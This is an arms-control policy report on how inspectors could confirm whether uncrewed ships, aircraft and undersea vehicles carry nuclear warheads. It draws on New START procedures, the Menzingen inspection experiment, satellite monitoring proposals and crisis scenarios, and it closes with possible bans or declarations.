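Inspectors sometimes need to confirm that an object is a warhead, for example because a treaty counts warheads or requires their destruction. A high neutron count is not enough, since a californium source could also produce one. More detailed measurements are harder to fake, but they may reveal how the weapon works. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), many people argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbids disclosing such information.

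The American team concluded that its Black Sea gamma readings revealed no sensitive details about the warhead, because it found that many different combinations of materials and dimensions would fit them. Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran was later told that scientists at Lawrence Livermore, a U.S. weapons laboratory, had inferred the warhead's general type by comparing the readings with a library of American designs. The same data can therefore reveal more to an experienced weapons state than to a country that has never built a bomb.

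Engineers have developed two main ways to confirm that an object is a warhead. With the attribute approach, the two sides agree on properties that a warhead must have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and the equipment checks for them. With template matching, the equipment compares the object with a known warhead of the same type, often called the "golden copy". Template matching is harder to fool because it uses more information, but that also puts more secrets at risk.

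Both approaches usually rely on an information barrier, equipment that takes the sensitive measurement but shows inspectors only a simple answer, such as a green or red light. The owner worries that the device might secretly store the full measurement for the inspectors to take home, while the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show green for anything. The National Academies call the owner's check of the equipment "certification" and the inspectors' check "authentication", and find that a more sophisticated barrier makes both harder.

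Modern electronics are a large part of the problem because neither side can be sure that a chip has no hidden function. A chip can contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built an information barrier without digital chips. It uses about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to X-ray or take apart. The detector's raw signal passes through only 15 of them.

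The system fires short pulses of neutrons through the object. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so a neutron's arrival time gives its energy. Each isotope absorbs neutrons strongly at particular energies. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive in time windows the two sides have agreed on, and a row of lights displays the total. The owner puts a foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam for both the golden copy and the object under test. Inspectors can see whether the two counts match, but cannot infer the object's composition from them.

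In a laboratory test, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, which stood in for the golden copy, from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Telling these plates apart is much easier than testing a complete warhead. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still tamper with a part before delivery, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the neutron generator.

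Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) applies a method from cryptography in which one side proves a claim without revealing anything else. In some versions, the owner prepares a "negative" of the golden copy's image. A matching warhead cancels it out, leaving a blank result, while a fake leaves a visible difference. The National Academies warn that even a slight misalignment could reveal the warhead's edges, and that real warheads of the same type are not identical.

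Template matching also works only if the golden copy is genuine. If the owner supplies a fake, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors could reduce this risk by choosing a deployed missile at random and taking the template from its warhead, since a state is unlikely to deploy many missiles with dummies. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) still treats the problem as open, because a full solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its weapons.

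Inspectors would not need a template or an information barrier to check an uncrewed vessel whose owner says it is unarmed, because a detector that finds only background radiation reveals nothing about a warhead's design. But a navy that neither confirms nor denies the presence of nuclear weapons would object even to a device that showed only a red or green light, because the light would reveal whether a weapon is aboard.

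## How inspectors could check an uncrewed ship, aircraft or undersea vessel

A radiation detector is useful only once inspectors have found the right object and its owner has let them get close to it. The United States and Russia worked out how to locate missiles and bombers and give inspectors access to them over three decades of treaties. Many of their methods would also work on an uncrewed vessel in port, but very few would at sea. The closest precedent, an attempt to limit nuclear cruise missiles on ordinary warships, ended without any inspections.

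### How inspectors checked missiles and bombers

Under New START, the two countries exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year, giving the type and location of each. Between exchanges, they notified each other when an item left the factory, moved to another base or changed status. Every missile and bomber also had a unique identifier, a kind of serial number that its owner applied and was not allowed to change. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* required the owner to put a missile's identifier on its first stage and repeat it on the canister and at or near the launcher. Inspectors could read the number without taking the missile out.

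Inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry, named the base they wanted to visit after they arrived, and compared what they found there with these records. A missile that had the wrong number or wasn't on the list would have been evidence of a violation. Mayhew and colleagues call this the lifecycle principle because the records cover each weapon from the factory to its destruction. A government that wanted an illegal missile would have had to keep it out of the records from the start as well as hide it during visits.

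Once inspectors named a base, the host had an hour to stop traffic there. *Inspections without Inspectors*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Morić and Korda, 2025), reports that Russia often used that hour to drive mobile missile launchers out. The treaty allowed this, but the practice shows how little notice an owner needs to move a vehicle or vessel.

Negotiators used counting rules where the real load was too hard to check. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Such rules can be very inaccurate. START I, the previous inspection treaty, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, its last data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed U.S. warheads, while the Pentagon put the real number below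 2,200. But the rules still constrained both countries, because neither could add missiles or bombers without raising its official total.

A counting rule can also remove the need to tell nuclear weapons from conventional ones. New START allowed the United States to put conventional warheads on ballistic missiles but counted those warheads as nuclear, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains. A future treaty could likewise count every uncrewed ship with a certain launcher as nuclear-armed, so inspectors would only have to count ships. But a navy with 30 conventional missile ships would probably reject the rule, because those ships would use up part of its nuclear limit.

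### How they told nuclear from non-nuclear

New START inspectors tested an object that the host had declared non-nuclear by comparing the neutron count close to it with the natural background. The treaty specified counting times of 5 to 150 seconds and a weak neutron source for checking that the detector worked. Sandia, a U.S. weapons laboratory, designed the first of these detectors in the late 1980s to distinguish missiles banned by the 1987 treaty from permitted longer-range ones, according to Sandia Lab News.

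*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, ed., 2023), a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes two limits of the test. The test works only if the other side's warheads contain plutonium, and only if nothing around the object blocks the radiation. For the second reason, the treaty did not allow containers during the measurement. A missile launcher inside a shipping container would therefore need a different test, or the owner would have to open the container.

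For bombers, inspectors mostly relied on observable differences, which are visible features that show whether an aircraft can perform a nuclear mission. A country with both nuclear and conventional versions of a bomber displayed them to the other side and photographed the features that distinguished them. Inspectors later looked for those features. Nuclear-capable B-52s, for example, have a fin about 30 centimetres long on each side of the fuselage that the conventional ones lack.

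Under START I, inspectors could look inside a bomber only at areas related to its specified distinguishing features, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 4 to the Inspection Protocol*. This limit let the owner keep most of the aircraft's electronics secret.

The two countries still disagreed about how permanent a conversion had to be. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm the United States had made 41 B-52s and 56 submarine launch tubes incapable of nuclear use. The United States replied that its conversions met the treaty's requirements. Converting a B-52 involved removing equipment such as the switch that enables nuclear weapons, and inspectors could at least see that it was gone. An uncrewed aircraft has no cockpit and might use software to enable the weapons instead. Software is much easier to change back and much harder to inspect, which is also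 a problem for checking a pledge of human control.

### The cruise missiles that nobody inspected

In the 1980s the U.S. Navy began putting nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles on surface ships and attack submarines. The nuclear missiles looked almost identical to conventional Tomahawks and fit the same launchers, so a photograph of a ship could not show which kind it carried. An uncrewed ship with a general-purpose missile launcher would raise the same problem.

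At their Washington summit in December 1987, President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to look for a way to limit long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea, separately from START's main limits. Soviet officials wanted inspections with radiation detectors, the idea behind the Black Sea experiment. U.S. officials objected that a navy could hide such small missiles in too many places and too easily swap conventional ones for nuclear ones. They also had a strong interest in avoiding limits because the Navy was buying thousands of conventional Tomahawks and did not want Soviet inspectors aboard its submarines.

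The policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons, which dates from the late 1950s, made a compromise harder. It forces an enemy to treat every capable ship as possibly nuclear-armed, and it spares allied governments from telling their voters whether a visiting ship carries nuclear weapons. But it works only if the Navy applies it to every ship. If officers said that nine ships carried no nuclear weapons and refused to comment on the tenth, everyone would know that the tenth was carrying them. An inspection that cleared even one ship would have undermined the policy in the same way.

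The two governments therefore settled for declarations, which they issued alongside START in 1991. Each promised to state every year the maximum number of nuclear cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres that it planned to deploy at sea over the next five years, and to keep that number at or below 880. These promises were politically binding but not part of the treaty, and they did not provide for inspections. The yearly statements gave only national totals, with no information about any particular ship.

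The ceiling barely constrained the United States, which had planned to buy about 750 nuclear Tomahawks. Within months the ceiling hardly mattered, because Bush's 1991 withdrawal of tactical nuclear weapons included these missiles, and Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals. Neither government could inspect the other's ships to confirm that the weapons had been removed.

New Zealand faced the same question without a treaty. In 1985 it turned away the American destroyer Buchanan because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons, and the United States then suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand. A 1987 New Zealand law lets foreign warships in only if the prime minister is satisfied that they carry no nuclear weapons. In 2016 the prime minister approved a visit by another American destroyer, the Sampson, although nobody had inspected it and the United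 States still would not say whether individual ships carried nuclear weapons.

By then it was public knowledge that U.S. surface ships no longer carried nuclear weapons, so New Zealand could draw its own conclusion. For now, the same fact is the best evidence that American uncrewed ships carry no nuclear weapons. That evidence will weaken if the Navy deploys its planned nuclear cruise missile at sea in the 2030s, especially if the missile fits launchers used on many ships.

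### The Menzingen experiment

Inspectors do not need to learn anything about how nuclear weapons work to confirm that a place holds none. On March 8, 2023, UNIDIR and its partners tested such an inspection at a former Swiss air-defence base near Menzingen, which measures about 600 by 400 metres and has 32 hardened bunkers. In the scenario, two states had promised to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Six people played the inspectors, six played the hosts and six observed.

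The hosts' map separated possible weapon stores from other buildings, but when the inspectors walked the site, they found several structures it left out. One was a bunker that looked identical to the declared stores. The hosts said it was part of the launch control system and refused to open it, so the inspectors measured the door, took an instant photograph and recorded a formal challenge. Podvig concluded that future inspectors should be able to enter every building, after the hosts have covered any sensitive equipment.

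Inside two bunkers, simple checks worked surprisingly well. One inspector partly lifted a pallet holding a missile box, which suggested the load weighed less than 100 kilograms, probably too little for a nuclear weapon. A member of the host team tapped on containers, which sounded empty. These checks depended on the host's cooperation, since the rules the two teams had agreed on did not require the host to allow them.

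The radiation tests were harder. The team had put a neutron source in a container in one bunker and left an identical container empty in the next. The source emitted over 90,000 neutrons a second, about a quarter of the output that Fetter and his co-authors calculated for a plutonium warhead. The inspectors did not know which container was which. They measured the background outside and got 13 counts in 150 seconds. They would report an anomaly if a container exceeded the background by more than four standard deviations:

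13 + 4 × √13 ≈ 27.4, which they rounded up to 28

The container with the source gave 4,485 counts, clearly an anomaly. But the empty container gave 45, so the inspectors had to report an anomaly there too. Neutrons had most likely leaked in from the bunker next door. After the team removed the source, the reading in the empty bunker fell to 1.5 counts, far below the level outside.

A second device measured gamma rays to detect uranium and plutonium. It correctly detected 800 grams of uranium-238 in one container and narrowly avoided another false alarm on an empty one. The empty container gave 130 counts above background in the part of the spectrum used for plutonium, and 146 would have triggered the alarm. The inspectors could not move the container, so they had measured the background by pointing the detector at a different wall, where the natural radiation was probably slightly different.

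To check for shielding, the inspectors also placed a strong gamma source behind the container and measured how much of its radiation came through. If the walls had blocked too much, the result would have been "inconclusive" instead of "absence confirmed". New START's neutron test did not include this check.

Because of the false alarm, the inspectors reported that they could not confirm the site was free of nuclear weapons. A real treaty commission would then have had to resolve a dispute about an empty box. A host could also cause the opposite error by hiding a radiation source nearby while inspectors measured the background, then removing it before they tested the container. The threshold would then be too high, and a real warhead might pass.

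The experiment involved no real warhead, and the hosts were following a script. Its main lesson still applies to ships, where background radiation is already uneven and an armed container further along the deck could raise it a lot. Ideally, a crane would move the suspect container to an empty part of the pier where inspectors had already measured the background.

Podvig also explains why inspecting storage sites can be more useful than inspecting the aircraft or missiles. Russia and the United States keep their tactical nuclear weapons in a small number of heavily guarded stores and do not load them in peacetime. If a base has no such store and no nuclear weapons in its bunkers, its aircraft are very unlikely to be carrying any. Inspectors could check a port in the same way if its uncrewed ships stay there until a crisis. But this would not work for a vessel that takes a warhead on patrol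 for weeks, because an empty store could mean that the warhead is at sea.

### Inspections without inspectors

Because Russia refused to allow regular visits, Morić and Korda proposed doing without them. In November 2025, three months before New START expired, they suggested that the United States and Russia keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data, and do most of the checking by satellite. Each side would help the other's satellites see its weapons. They call this "cooperative technical means", in contrast to the "national technical means" that a state uses on its own.

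For example, the inspecting side would choose a missile silo and a time, and the host would open the silo door as a satellite passed over. The host could also remove a missile's nose cone so that a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large painted codes that are legible in satellite images. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would look for vehicle tracks near weapon stores. The host could also lay metal chains across the access roads, so that radar could detect when passing trucks moved them.

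Satellites can now do part of this checking. In 2019 President Trump posted a secret picture of an Iranian launch site, which showed that U.S. spy satellites could capture details of 10 centimetres or less. The best widely available commercial images show details of about 30 centimetres. In one such picture of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether the tubes held missiles or only protective seals. No satellite can distinguish a nuclear warhead from a dummy, so counting re-entry vehicles gives only an upper limit on the number of nuclear warheads.

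The proposal is most convincing for large, slow changes. Building a silo takes months, and loading a large Russian missile into one takes about 12 hours, by one American estimate. A satellite that passes every few hours would probably catch the work. The claim that remote checks could eventually approach New START's reliability is more doubtful, because satellites cannot test an object for radiation as the treaty's inspectors could. Russia and the United States have not adopted the plan.

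Morić and Korda do not discuss uncrewed ships or aircraft. For their method to work on these, the gap between satellite passes would have to be shorter than the time it takes to load a weapon, and a crane can put a container on a ship in minutes. An agreement could slow loading, for instance by requiring a navy to leave each missile container on an open pier for a day first. Fixed cameras could cover the gaps between passes. At Menzingen, the team approached six commercial satellite companies and only two could provide suitable images in the required two days, although a government could pay for better coverage.

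### A surface vessel with a container launcher

The first case is a ship like the Navy's medium-sized uncrewed vessels, with a missile launcher inside a standard container. Satellites can find the ship in port and usually identify its class. According to a 1996 U.S. government table that Morić and Korda reproduce, precisely identifying a ship requires images with a resolution of 0.6 to 1.5 metres, which companies now sell. Satellite images can also show containers on the deck, and perhaps the extra guards and vehicles that would accompany a nuclear weapon, but they cannot show what is inside a closed container.

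In port, inspectors could check an uncrewed ship for nuclear weapons fairly well if the owner opened the missile container. They could count the missiles, compare their identifiers with a list and hold a neutron detector against each one. If the owner refused to open the container, inspectors would need a method that also checks for shielding, like the gamma test at Menzingen. They would also have to search the rest of the ship, but an uncrewed ship has fewer places to look because it has no cabins or kitchens.

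The result would be valid only until someone changed the container, which could happen at the next pier and perhaps at sea. In October 2024 the U.S. Navy tested a way to reload missile launchers under way by moving an empty canister from a supply ship to the cruiser Chosin. Inspectors could put tamper-proof seals on the container and its fastenings. New START allowed each inspection team to bring 100 such seals. The owner would have to explain a broken seal, though it would not prove that the ship had carried a nuclear weapon.

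Inspectors could also visit ships at random. Suppose a navy has 30 uncrewed ships and secretly arms three of them. If inspectors examine ten different ships and never make a mistake, the chance that they find at least one of the three is:

1 − (20 × 19 × 18) / (30 × 29 × 28) ≈ 72%

With only one armed ship, the chance falls to 33%. Both figures assume that every ship is equally likely to be available for inspection. If the navy keeps its armed ships at sea whenever inspectors are in the country, the chance is zero. An agreement would therefore need to let inspectors name a ship, not just a port, and require the owner to bring it in within a few days without letting it meet another vessel.

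At sea, a helicopter could repeat the Black Sea neutron search from about 30 metres, but finding nothing would not prove that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. Inspectors could learn more by boarding, but they would need the owner's consent because warships and other government ships are immune from foreign interference on the high seas.

### A long-range aircraft with an internal bay

The second case is an uncrewed bomber, or a B-21 that its owner flies without a crew. Inspectors can use satellites to count such aircraft when they are parked outside, and a painted code on each would let inspectors tell them apart. Satellite images cannot show a bomb in the bay, even with the doors open, because the bay is on the underside, so the owner would have to place a camera or a mirror underneath.

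Inspectors at the base could ask the host to open the aircraft's bay and could test covered objects with a neutron detector, a procedure New START applied to objects on or in a heavy bomber. They could also check whether the aircraft had the wiring and attachments for nuclear weapons. That check would be of little use for the B-21 because it is dual-capable. A rule that counts every B-21 as nuclear, whether or not it has a crew, would work better.

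A finding that the bay is empty is valid only until ground staff load a weapon, which could be the same day. NATO aircraft at the highest level of alert, with nuclear bombs already loaded, can take off in less than 15 minutes. Finding that an aircraft lacks nuclear wiring would be valid for longer, because installing the wiring takes more time and might require a factory or a specialised hangar that satellites could watch.

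Inspectors could check almost nothing in flight. A detector would have to fly close alongside, and at airliner height cosmic rays produce a few hundred times as many neutrons as at sea level. With a background 300 times higher, the 100-kilogram detector in the earlier example would need about two hours to detect the plutonium warhead from 30 metres. The signal would be only about 0.2% of the background, so a tiny error in estimating the background would ruin the measurement.

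Aircraft have one advantage for inspectors, because most long-range missions end within a day or two, whereas a ship might stay away for months. The aircraft return to one of a few suitable runways, so inspectors could watch departures and returns at the declared bases.

### A large undersea vehicle

The third case is a vehicle the size of Poseidon or China's AJX002, about 20 metres long. It is easy to see from space on a pier or a trailer, but it can also fit in an ordinary shed or, in Poseidon's case, inside a larger submarine, and satellites can't track it once it dives.

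Inspectors could examine such a vehicle ashore more thoroughly than a full-sized submarine. The owner could lift it out of the water and open the payload section, and inspectors could then measure the space inside and test its contents. If the vehicle had a reactor, they would have to account for its neutrons by measuring the payload separately or relying on gamma rays. Russia says Poseidon is a nuclear weapon, so inspectors would mainly need to count the vehicles and confirm where they were.

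The inspection result would remain valid after departure until the vehicle could meet a ship or submarine that might change its payload. Seals would be especially useful because there would be no crew who needed to open the payload section during a patrol. If the seals were intact when the vehicle returned, inspectors could be fairly confident that nobody had opened the section while it was away. But they would learn this weeks late, and a vehicle on a wartime mission might never return. The seals would also have to survive pressure, salt water and ordinary collisions.

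No radiation detector could check an undersea vehicle while it was submerged, but the vehicle could surface for inspection at an agreed time and place. The owner might accept this for a vehicle that gathers data or lays mines, but would refuse it for a nuclear weapon that depends on hiding to survive an attack, because surfacing would reveal its location.

The table compares the three cases, assuming that the owner cooperates in port but not necessarily elsewhere.

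| | Surface vessel with container launcher | Long-range aircraft with internal bay | Large undersea vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What satellites see | The ship, its containers and some loading work | The parked aircraft and its markings, but not the bay | The vehicle ashore or on the surface |
| What inspectors could settle at a port or base | Whether an opened container holds a plutonium warhead; a closed one needs a shielding check | Whether the bay is empty and whether nuclear wiring is present | Whether an opened payload section is empty or holds a plutonium warhead |
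| How long the result lasts | Until the next chance to swap the container; seals would show tampering later | Hours for an empty bay; longer for missing wiring | Until the next chance to change the payload; seals could cover a whole patrol, but only afterwards |
| What anyone could check at sea or in flight | An unshielded plutonium warhead, from tens of metres | Almost nothing | Nothing under water; some checks if it surfaces |

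### Which problems come from removing the crew

Most of these difficulties already exist with crewed forces, so putting crews on uncrewed vessels would not solve them. A crewed destroyer can carry conventional and nuclear missiles that look alike, and a crewed bomber can load a different weapon after inspectors leave. Shielding blocks radiation whether or not sailors are aboard, and a navy's secrecy about nuclear weapons applies to all its ships. The START negotiators failed to agree on inspections for warships with crews of hundreds.

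The lack of a crew does add some problems. An uncrewed ship can leave port as soon as someone sends a command, so even an hour's notice of an inspection may give it time to leave. Navies may also buy many small ships instead of a few large ones, which would give inspectors more to check and the owner more places to hide a weapon. Finally, inspectors can't look for the outward signs of a nuclear-trained crew.

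An uncrewed ship has nobody aboard to receive inspectors at sea. On a crewed ship, an officer can answer a radio call, shut down dangerous equipment and open a hatch. An uncrewed ship would need an escort team to meet it, and if it carried a weapon with anti-theft sensors, an unplanned boarding might trigger them. Podvig notes that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that an owner's refusal to cooperate or explain has been the most reliable sign of one. Without a crew, inspectors lose that evidence, because a ship's failure to respond may mean that the owner is hiding something or that the radio link has failed.

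Uncrewed ships also have a less clear legal status than crewed ones, because the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its having a crew "under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed ship would probably still be immune from boarding on the high seas as a government vessel on non-commercial service. But a government that wanted to seize one could exploit the doubt, so an inspection agreement would need to specify which uncrewed vessels it protects.

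In other ways, removing the crew makes inspection easier. Inspectors could seal almost every hatch before departure, which is impossible on a ship where people live and work. They could search a smaller vessel faster and would see fewer secrets. An owner that wanted to prove its uncrewed ships were conventional could also build them with launchers too short for any nuclear missile it had. Inspectors could check the length with a tape measure, and the measurement would stay valid until a shipyard rebuilt the launcher.

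## Crisis risks of not knowing, and agreements that would reduce them

Inspectors can examine an uncrewed vessel only when its owner presents it. A navy that finds one near its coast during a crisis has to decide what to do, perhaps within hours and without an inspection.

### An unknown vessel near a submarine base

Suppose the United States and China are close to war over Taiwan. U.S. Navy sonar detects an object 40 kilometres off the coast of Washington State, near the route that U.S. missile submarines take from their base at Bangor to the Pacific. The object is about 20 metres long and moves at 4 knots. Analysts judge from its size and behaviour that it probably has no crew.

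The vessel may lawfully be there because it is more than about 22 kilometres from a coast. Within that distance, the law of the sea requires undersea vehicles to surface and show a flag.

The Navy knows the vessel's position, course and approximate size. It does not know who owns the vessel, since both Russia and China have vehicles of roughly that length. It cannot check the payload for a nuclear warhead, because seawater blocks a warhead's radiation. It also cannot tell what the vessel is doing or whether the owner still controls it. The vessel might be recording the sounds of passing submarines, carrying mines or a nuclear warhead, or drifting after a fault. Satellite images might show that a similar vehicle has left a Chinese port, but not what it was carrying.

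If the vessel is only listening and the Navy believes it is nuclear-armed, the United States might rush its submarines to sea, disperse its bombers and raise its nuclear alert. China would see nuclear preparations that it believed it had not provoked, and might ready its own missiles. If the vessel does carry a warhead and the Navy takes it for a survey drone, the base and every submarine in port would remain in danger. The Navy might also attack the vessel without realising that it was part of another country's nuclear force.

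Both kinds of mistake have happened. *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton 2020) describes a probable false positive from October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and several Arab states. American sensors seemed to detect radiation from a Soviet freighter, the Mezhdurechensk, and officials suspected that it was taking nuclear warheads to Egypt. The suspicion contributed to a U.S. nuclear alert on October 24, which was also a warning to Moscow not to send troops. By one account, the alert led the Soviet Union to issue a preliminary order to some of its missile forces. On October 26, the CIA told President Richard Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying warheads, but by October 30 it said only that this was possible. Later tests showed that the sensors often registered radiation that was not there.

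The opposite mistake occurred in Cuba in 1962. U.S. analysts identified conventional coastal-defence missiles at four sites and assumed that similar missiles still in their crates were conventional too. The crated missiles were nuclear, and the Soviet Union had sent about 80 warheads for them. American officers planned an invasion without knowing this. An analyst who has seen ten unarmed undersea vehicles of one type could easily assume that the eleventh is unarmed too.

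Acton finds that leaders tend to assume a weapon is nuclear when the evidence is unclear. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose officials think losing the base would be 1,000 times as bad as the consequences of sinking a harmless vessel. If sinking the vessel would reliably save the base, doing so looks worthwhile whenever the chance of a nuclear attack exceeds about one in 1,000. Nobody could estimate such a small chance from a sonar track. The calculation also assumes that sinking a harmless vessel would have limited consequences, but doing so might start the war the officials fear.

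### Sinking, seizing or ignoring it

The risks of each response depend on what the vessel is carrying.

| Response | Vessel is only listening | Vessel has conventional weapons | Vessel has a nuclear warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink it | Owner loses equipment and may retaliate against a U.S. drone | Submarines are safer, but the owner may treat this as the first shot of a war | Attack may be averted, but plutonium may leak and the owner may fear for its other nuclear forces |
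| Seize it | Navy learns the owner and purpose, at the price of a diplomatic dispute | A mine or torpedo may kill the boarding team | United States holds another country's nuclear weapon, which the owner may try to recover or destroy |
| Ignore it | Owner learns how to recognise and follow U.S. submarines | Vessel may sink a submarine as it leaves | Base stays at risk until the vessel goes away |

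Sinking the vessel also destroys much of the evidence. If China then said the vessel had been a research drone, the United States might have to search the seabed to prove otherwise. American designers try to ensure that a blow or a fire cannot set off a nuclear explosion, but the Navy would not know whether any warhead aboard met the same standard.

In October 1962, U.S. destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. An uncrewed vessel avoids the risk of a captain panicking, but it has no one aboard to overrule a program that treats a nearby explosion as the start of a war.

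Violence may be easier to contain when there is no crew. CNAS describes uncrewed systems as a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, because a state can destroy one to show resolve without killing anyone. This reasoning holds only if both sides are confident that the system carries no nuclear weapon.

Usually the safest response would be to follow the vessel, keep submarines away from it and ask the likely owners about it. The Navy would probably have time to do this. Acton points out that doubts about a weapon can last for weeks before anyone fires it, but only minutes afterwards. But he also thinks the extra time makes escalation more likely in one respect, because it lets leaders choose steps short of nuclear war, such as an alert, which they are much more willing to take.

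Even proof that the vessel carried no nuclear weapons would not end the danger, because a conventional torpedo can sink a missile submarine. Acton (2018) similarly argues in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. An agreement that covered only warheads would therefore leave part of this crisis unresolved.

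### Decades of living with dual-capable forces

Sceptics can reply that states have coped with this kind of ambiguity since 1945. The bomber used at Hiroshima, the B-29, was designed for conventional bombing, and every U.S. aircraft that can deliver nuclear weapons today also has a conventional role. No mistake about what a plane or ship was carrying has led to nuclear war. Separate nuclear and conventional fleets would cost much more than shared ones. Doubt can also help keep the peace, because a leader who accepts that a missile might be nuclear may hesitate to attack it.

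The record is reassuring partly because of how states handle their warheads. Since 1968 the United States has had a policy of not flying live nuclear weapons on combat aircraft outside a crisis, and Russia reportedly has a similar one. An unidentified bomber in peacetime is therefore very unlikely to be carrying a nuclear weapon. Missile submarines go to sea armed, but other states already know what they carry. If an uncrewed vessel patrolled with a nuclear warhead in peacetime and looked like others that carried sonar or mines, other states would have no similar basis for judging whether it was nuclear-armed.

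The past is also a poor guide to severe crises because there have been few of them. In 1978 the United States raised the alert level at some strategic bases after two Soviet missile submarines approached the coast, even though it had identified them correctly and was not at war. If nuclear-armed and conventionally armed vessels were mixed at sea, identification might be impossible. Acton expects "acute and probably irresolvable ambiguity" if a single ship or submarine carries both kinds of weapon. The sceptics are right about peacetime, as long as warheads stay in storage, but their case is much less convincing once navies begin loading them in a war.

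### A ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed platforms

The most direct remedy is the ban that CNAS recommended to the United States and China. Either country could suspend the proposal's other rules at any time, but not the ban. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the U.S. team that negotiated New START, argues for starting with Russia in *The US and Russia can lead the way in banning nuclear-armed drones*, published in the Financial Times.

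Another proposal, in a Lawfare article, is for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to lead a total ban on nuclear systems that can fire independently. Compliance would depend on software, so the ban would be as hard to check as a pledge of human control. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that arms control may work in specific cases. A ban based on whether a vehicle has a crew is more promising than one on independent firing, because inspectors can see whether the vehicle has a cabin.

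They would still have to establish that the vehicle held no warhead. CNAS lists a nuclear payload among the things governments could not readily verify and advises them to focus on things they could, but its own proposed ban does not follow this advice. The ban may still be worth having, because neither the United States nor China has announced a plan that the ban would require it to give up.

A ban on a whole class of vehicle, whatever it carried, would be easier to monitor than a ban on nuclear payloads alone. Suppose two states banned all uncrewed undersea vehicles longer than 15 metres. A satellite image of one on a pier would then be evidence of a violation. If the agreement banned only nuclear payloads, the image would not show whether the vehicle carried one, so inspectors would have to check it before every patrol.

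A banned vehicle is also visible for much longer than a banned loading operation. Suppose satellites have a 2% chance each day of photographing a particular vehicle in the open, and the vehicle spends 200 days a year ashore. The chance of at least one image in a year is:

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

Loading a warhead takes part of one day, so the chance of capturing it in an image is about 2%, and that image might show only a closed container. The 98% figure assumes that each day offers an independent chance. An owner that always kept the vehicle in a shed would be much more likely to avoid detection.

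The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, regardless of their warheads. Gottemoeller (2025), in *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on an "Arms Race 2.0"*, credits U.S. national technical means with discovering that Russia was testing a forbidden missile. She also warns that the two countries' legal commitment not to interfere with each other's monitoring would end with New START. A new ban would need to restore that commitment. Otherwise, a country could legally hide its vehicles from satellites.

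Class bans also remove useful conventional weapons, so neither China nor the United States would readily give up its large undersea vehicles to prevent a nuclear role that neither has announced.

Modular launchers make a class ban unworkable for many surface ships. The launcher would look like a shipping container holding sensors or generators, and a crane could turn a permitted ship into a forbidden one in minutes by adding it. Governments could ban container launchers everywhere, but the U.S. Army uses similar ones on land. They could instead ban every uncrewed ship with enough deck space for a container, but that would rule out many of the ships navies want. Without either ban, inspectors would still have to check payloads.

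Russia would lose the most from a ban of either kind, because it would have to give up Poseidon. Whether it also had to give up Burevestnik would depend on whether negotiators treated that weapon as a missile or a drone. Russia may value the two weapons differently. After Russia tested Burevestnik in October 2025, Putin said the armed forces still had to work out how to use it, according to the Arms Control Association.

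Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe Russia's new delivery systems as ways around missile defences, so Moscow would probably want limits on those defences in return for limiting the systems. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggests a different trade: a successor to New START would limit Russia's Poseidon and Burevestnik and the U.S. hypersonic missile Dark Eagle. Trump wants a broader treaty, which makes such a trade conceivable. Gottemoeller (2026), in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, welcomes that aim and notes the common complaint that New START left out shorter-range nuclear weapons.

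### Declaring which classes are non-nuclear

A less demanding agreement would let states keep their vehicles but require them to say which have a nuclear role. Acton proposes that the United States, China and Russia declare, publicly or privately, whether each type of missile and aircraft they deploy is nuclear, conventional or dual-use. They could do the same for uncrewed ships and undersea vehicles.

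A declaration would give analysts a claim to check against other evidence, though it would not be proof on its own. If China declared that the AJX002 carries only conventional weapons, finding nuclear-weapons guards or warhead storage at its base would contradict the declaration. A state could still cheat by putting nuclear weapons on a few vehicles at a different site, and other governments might find out only from a defector or an intercepted message.

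One expert told CNAS that a promise about uncrewed vessels might conflict with the U.S. policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of nuclear weapons. The conflict seems manageable because the policy concerns particular ships and aircraft, and the United States already says that some types, such as the B-1B bomber, have no nuclear role.

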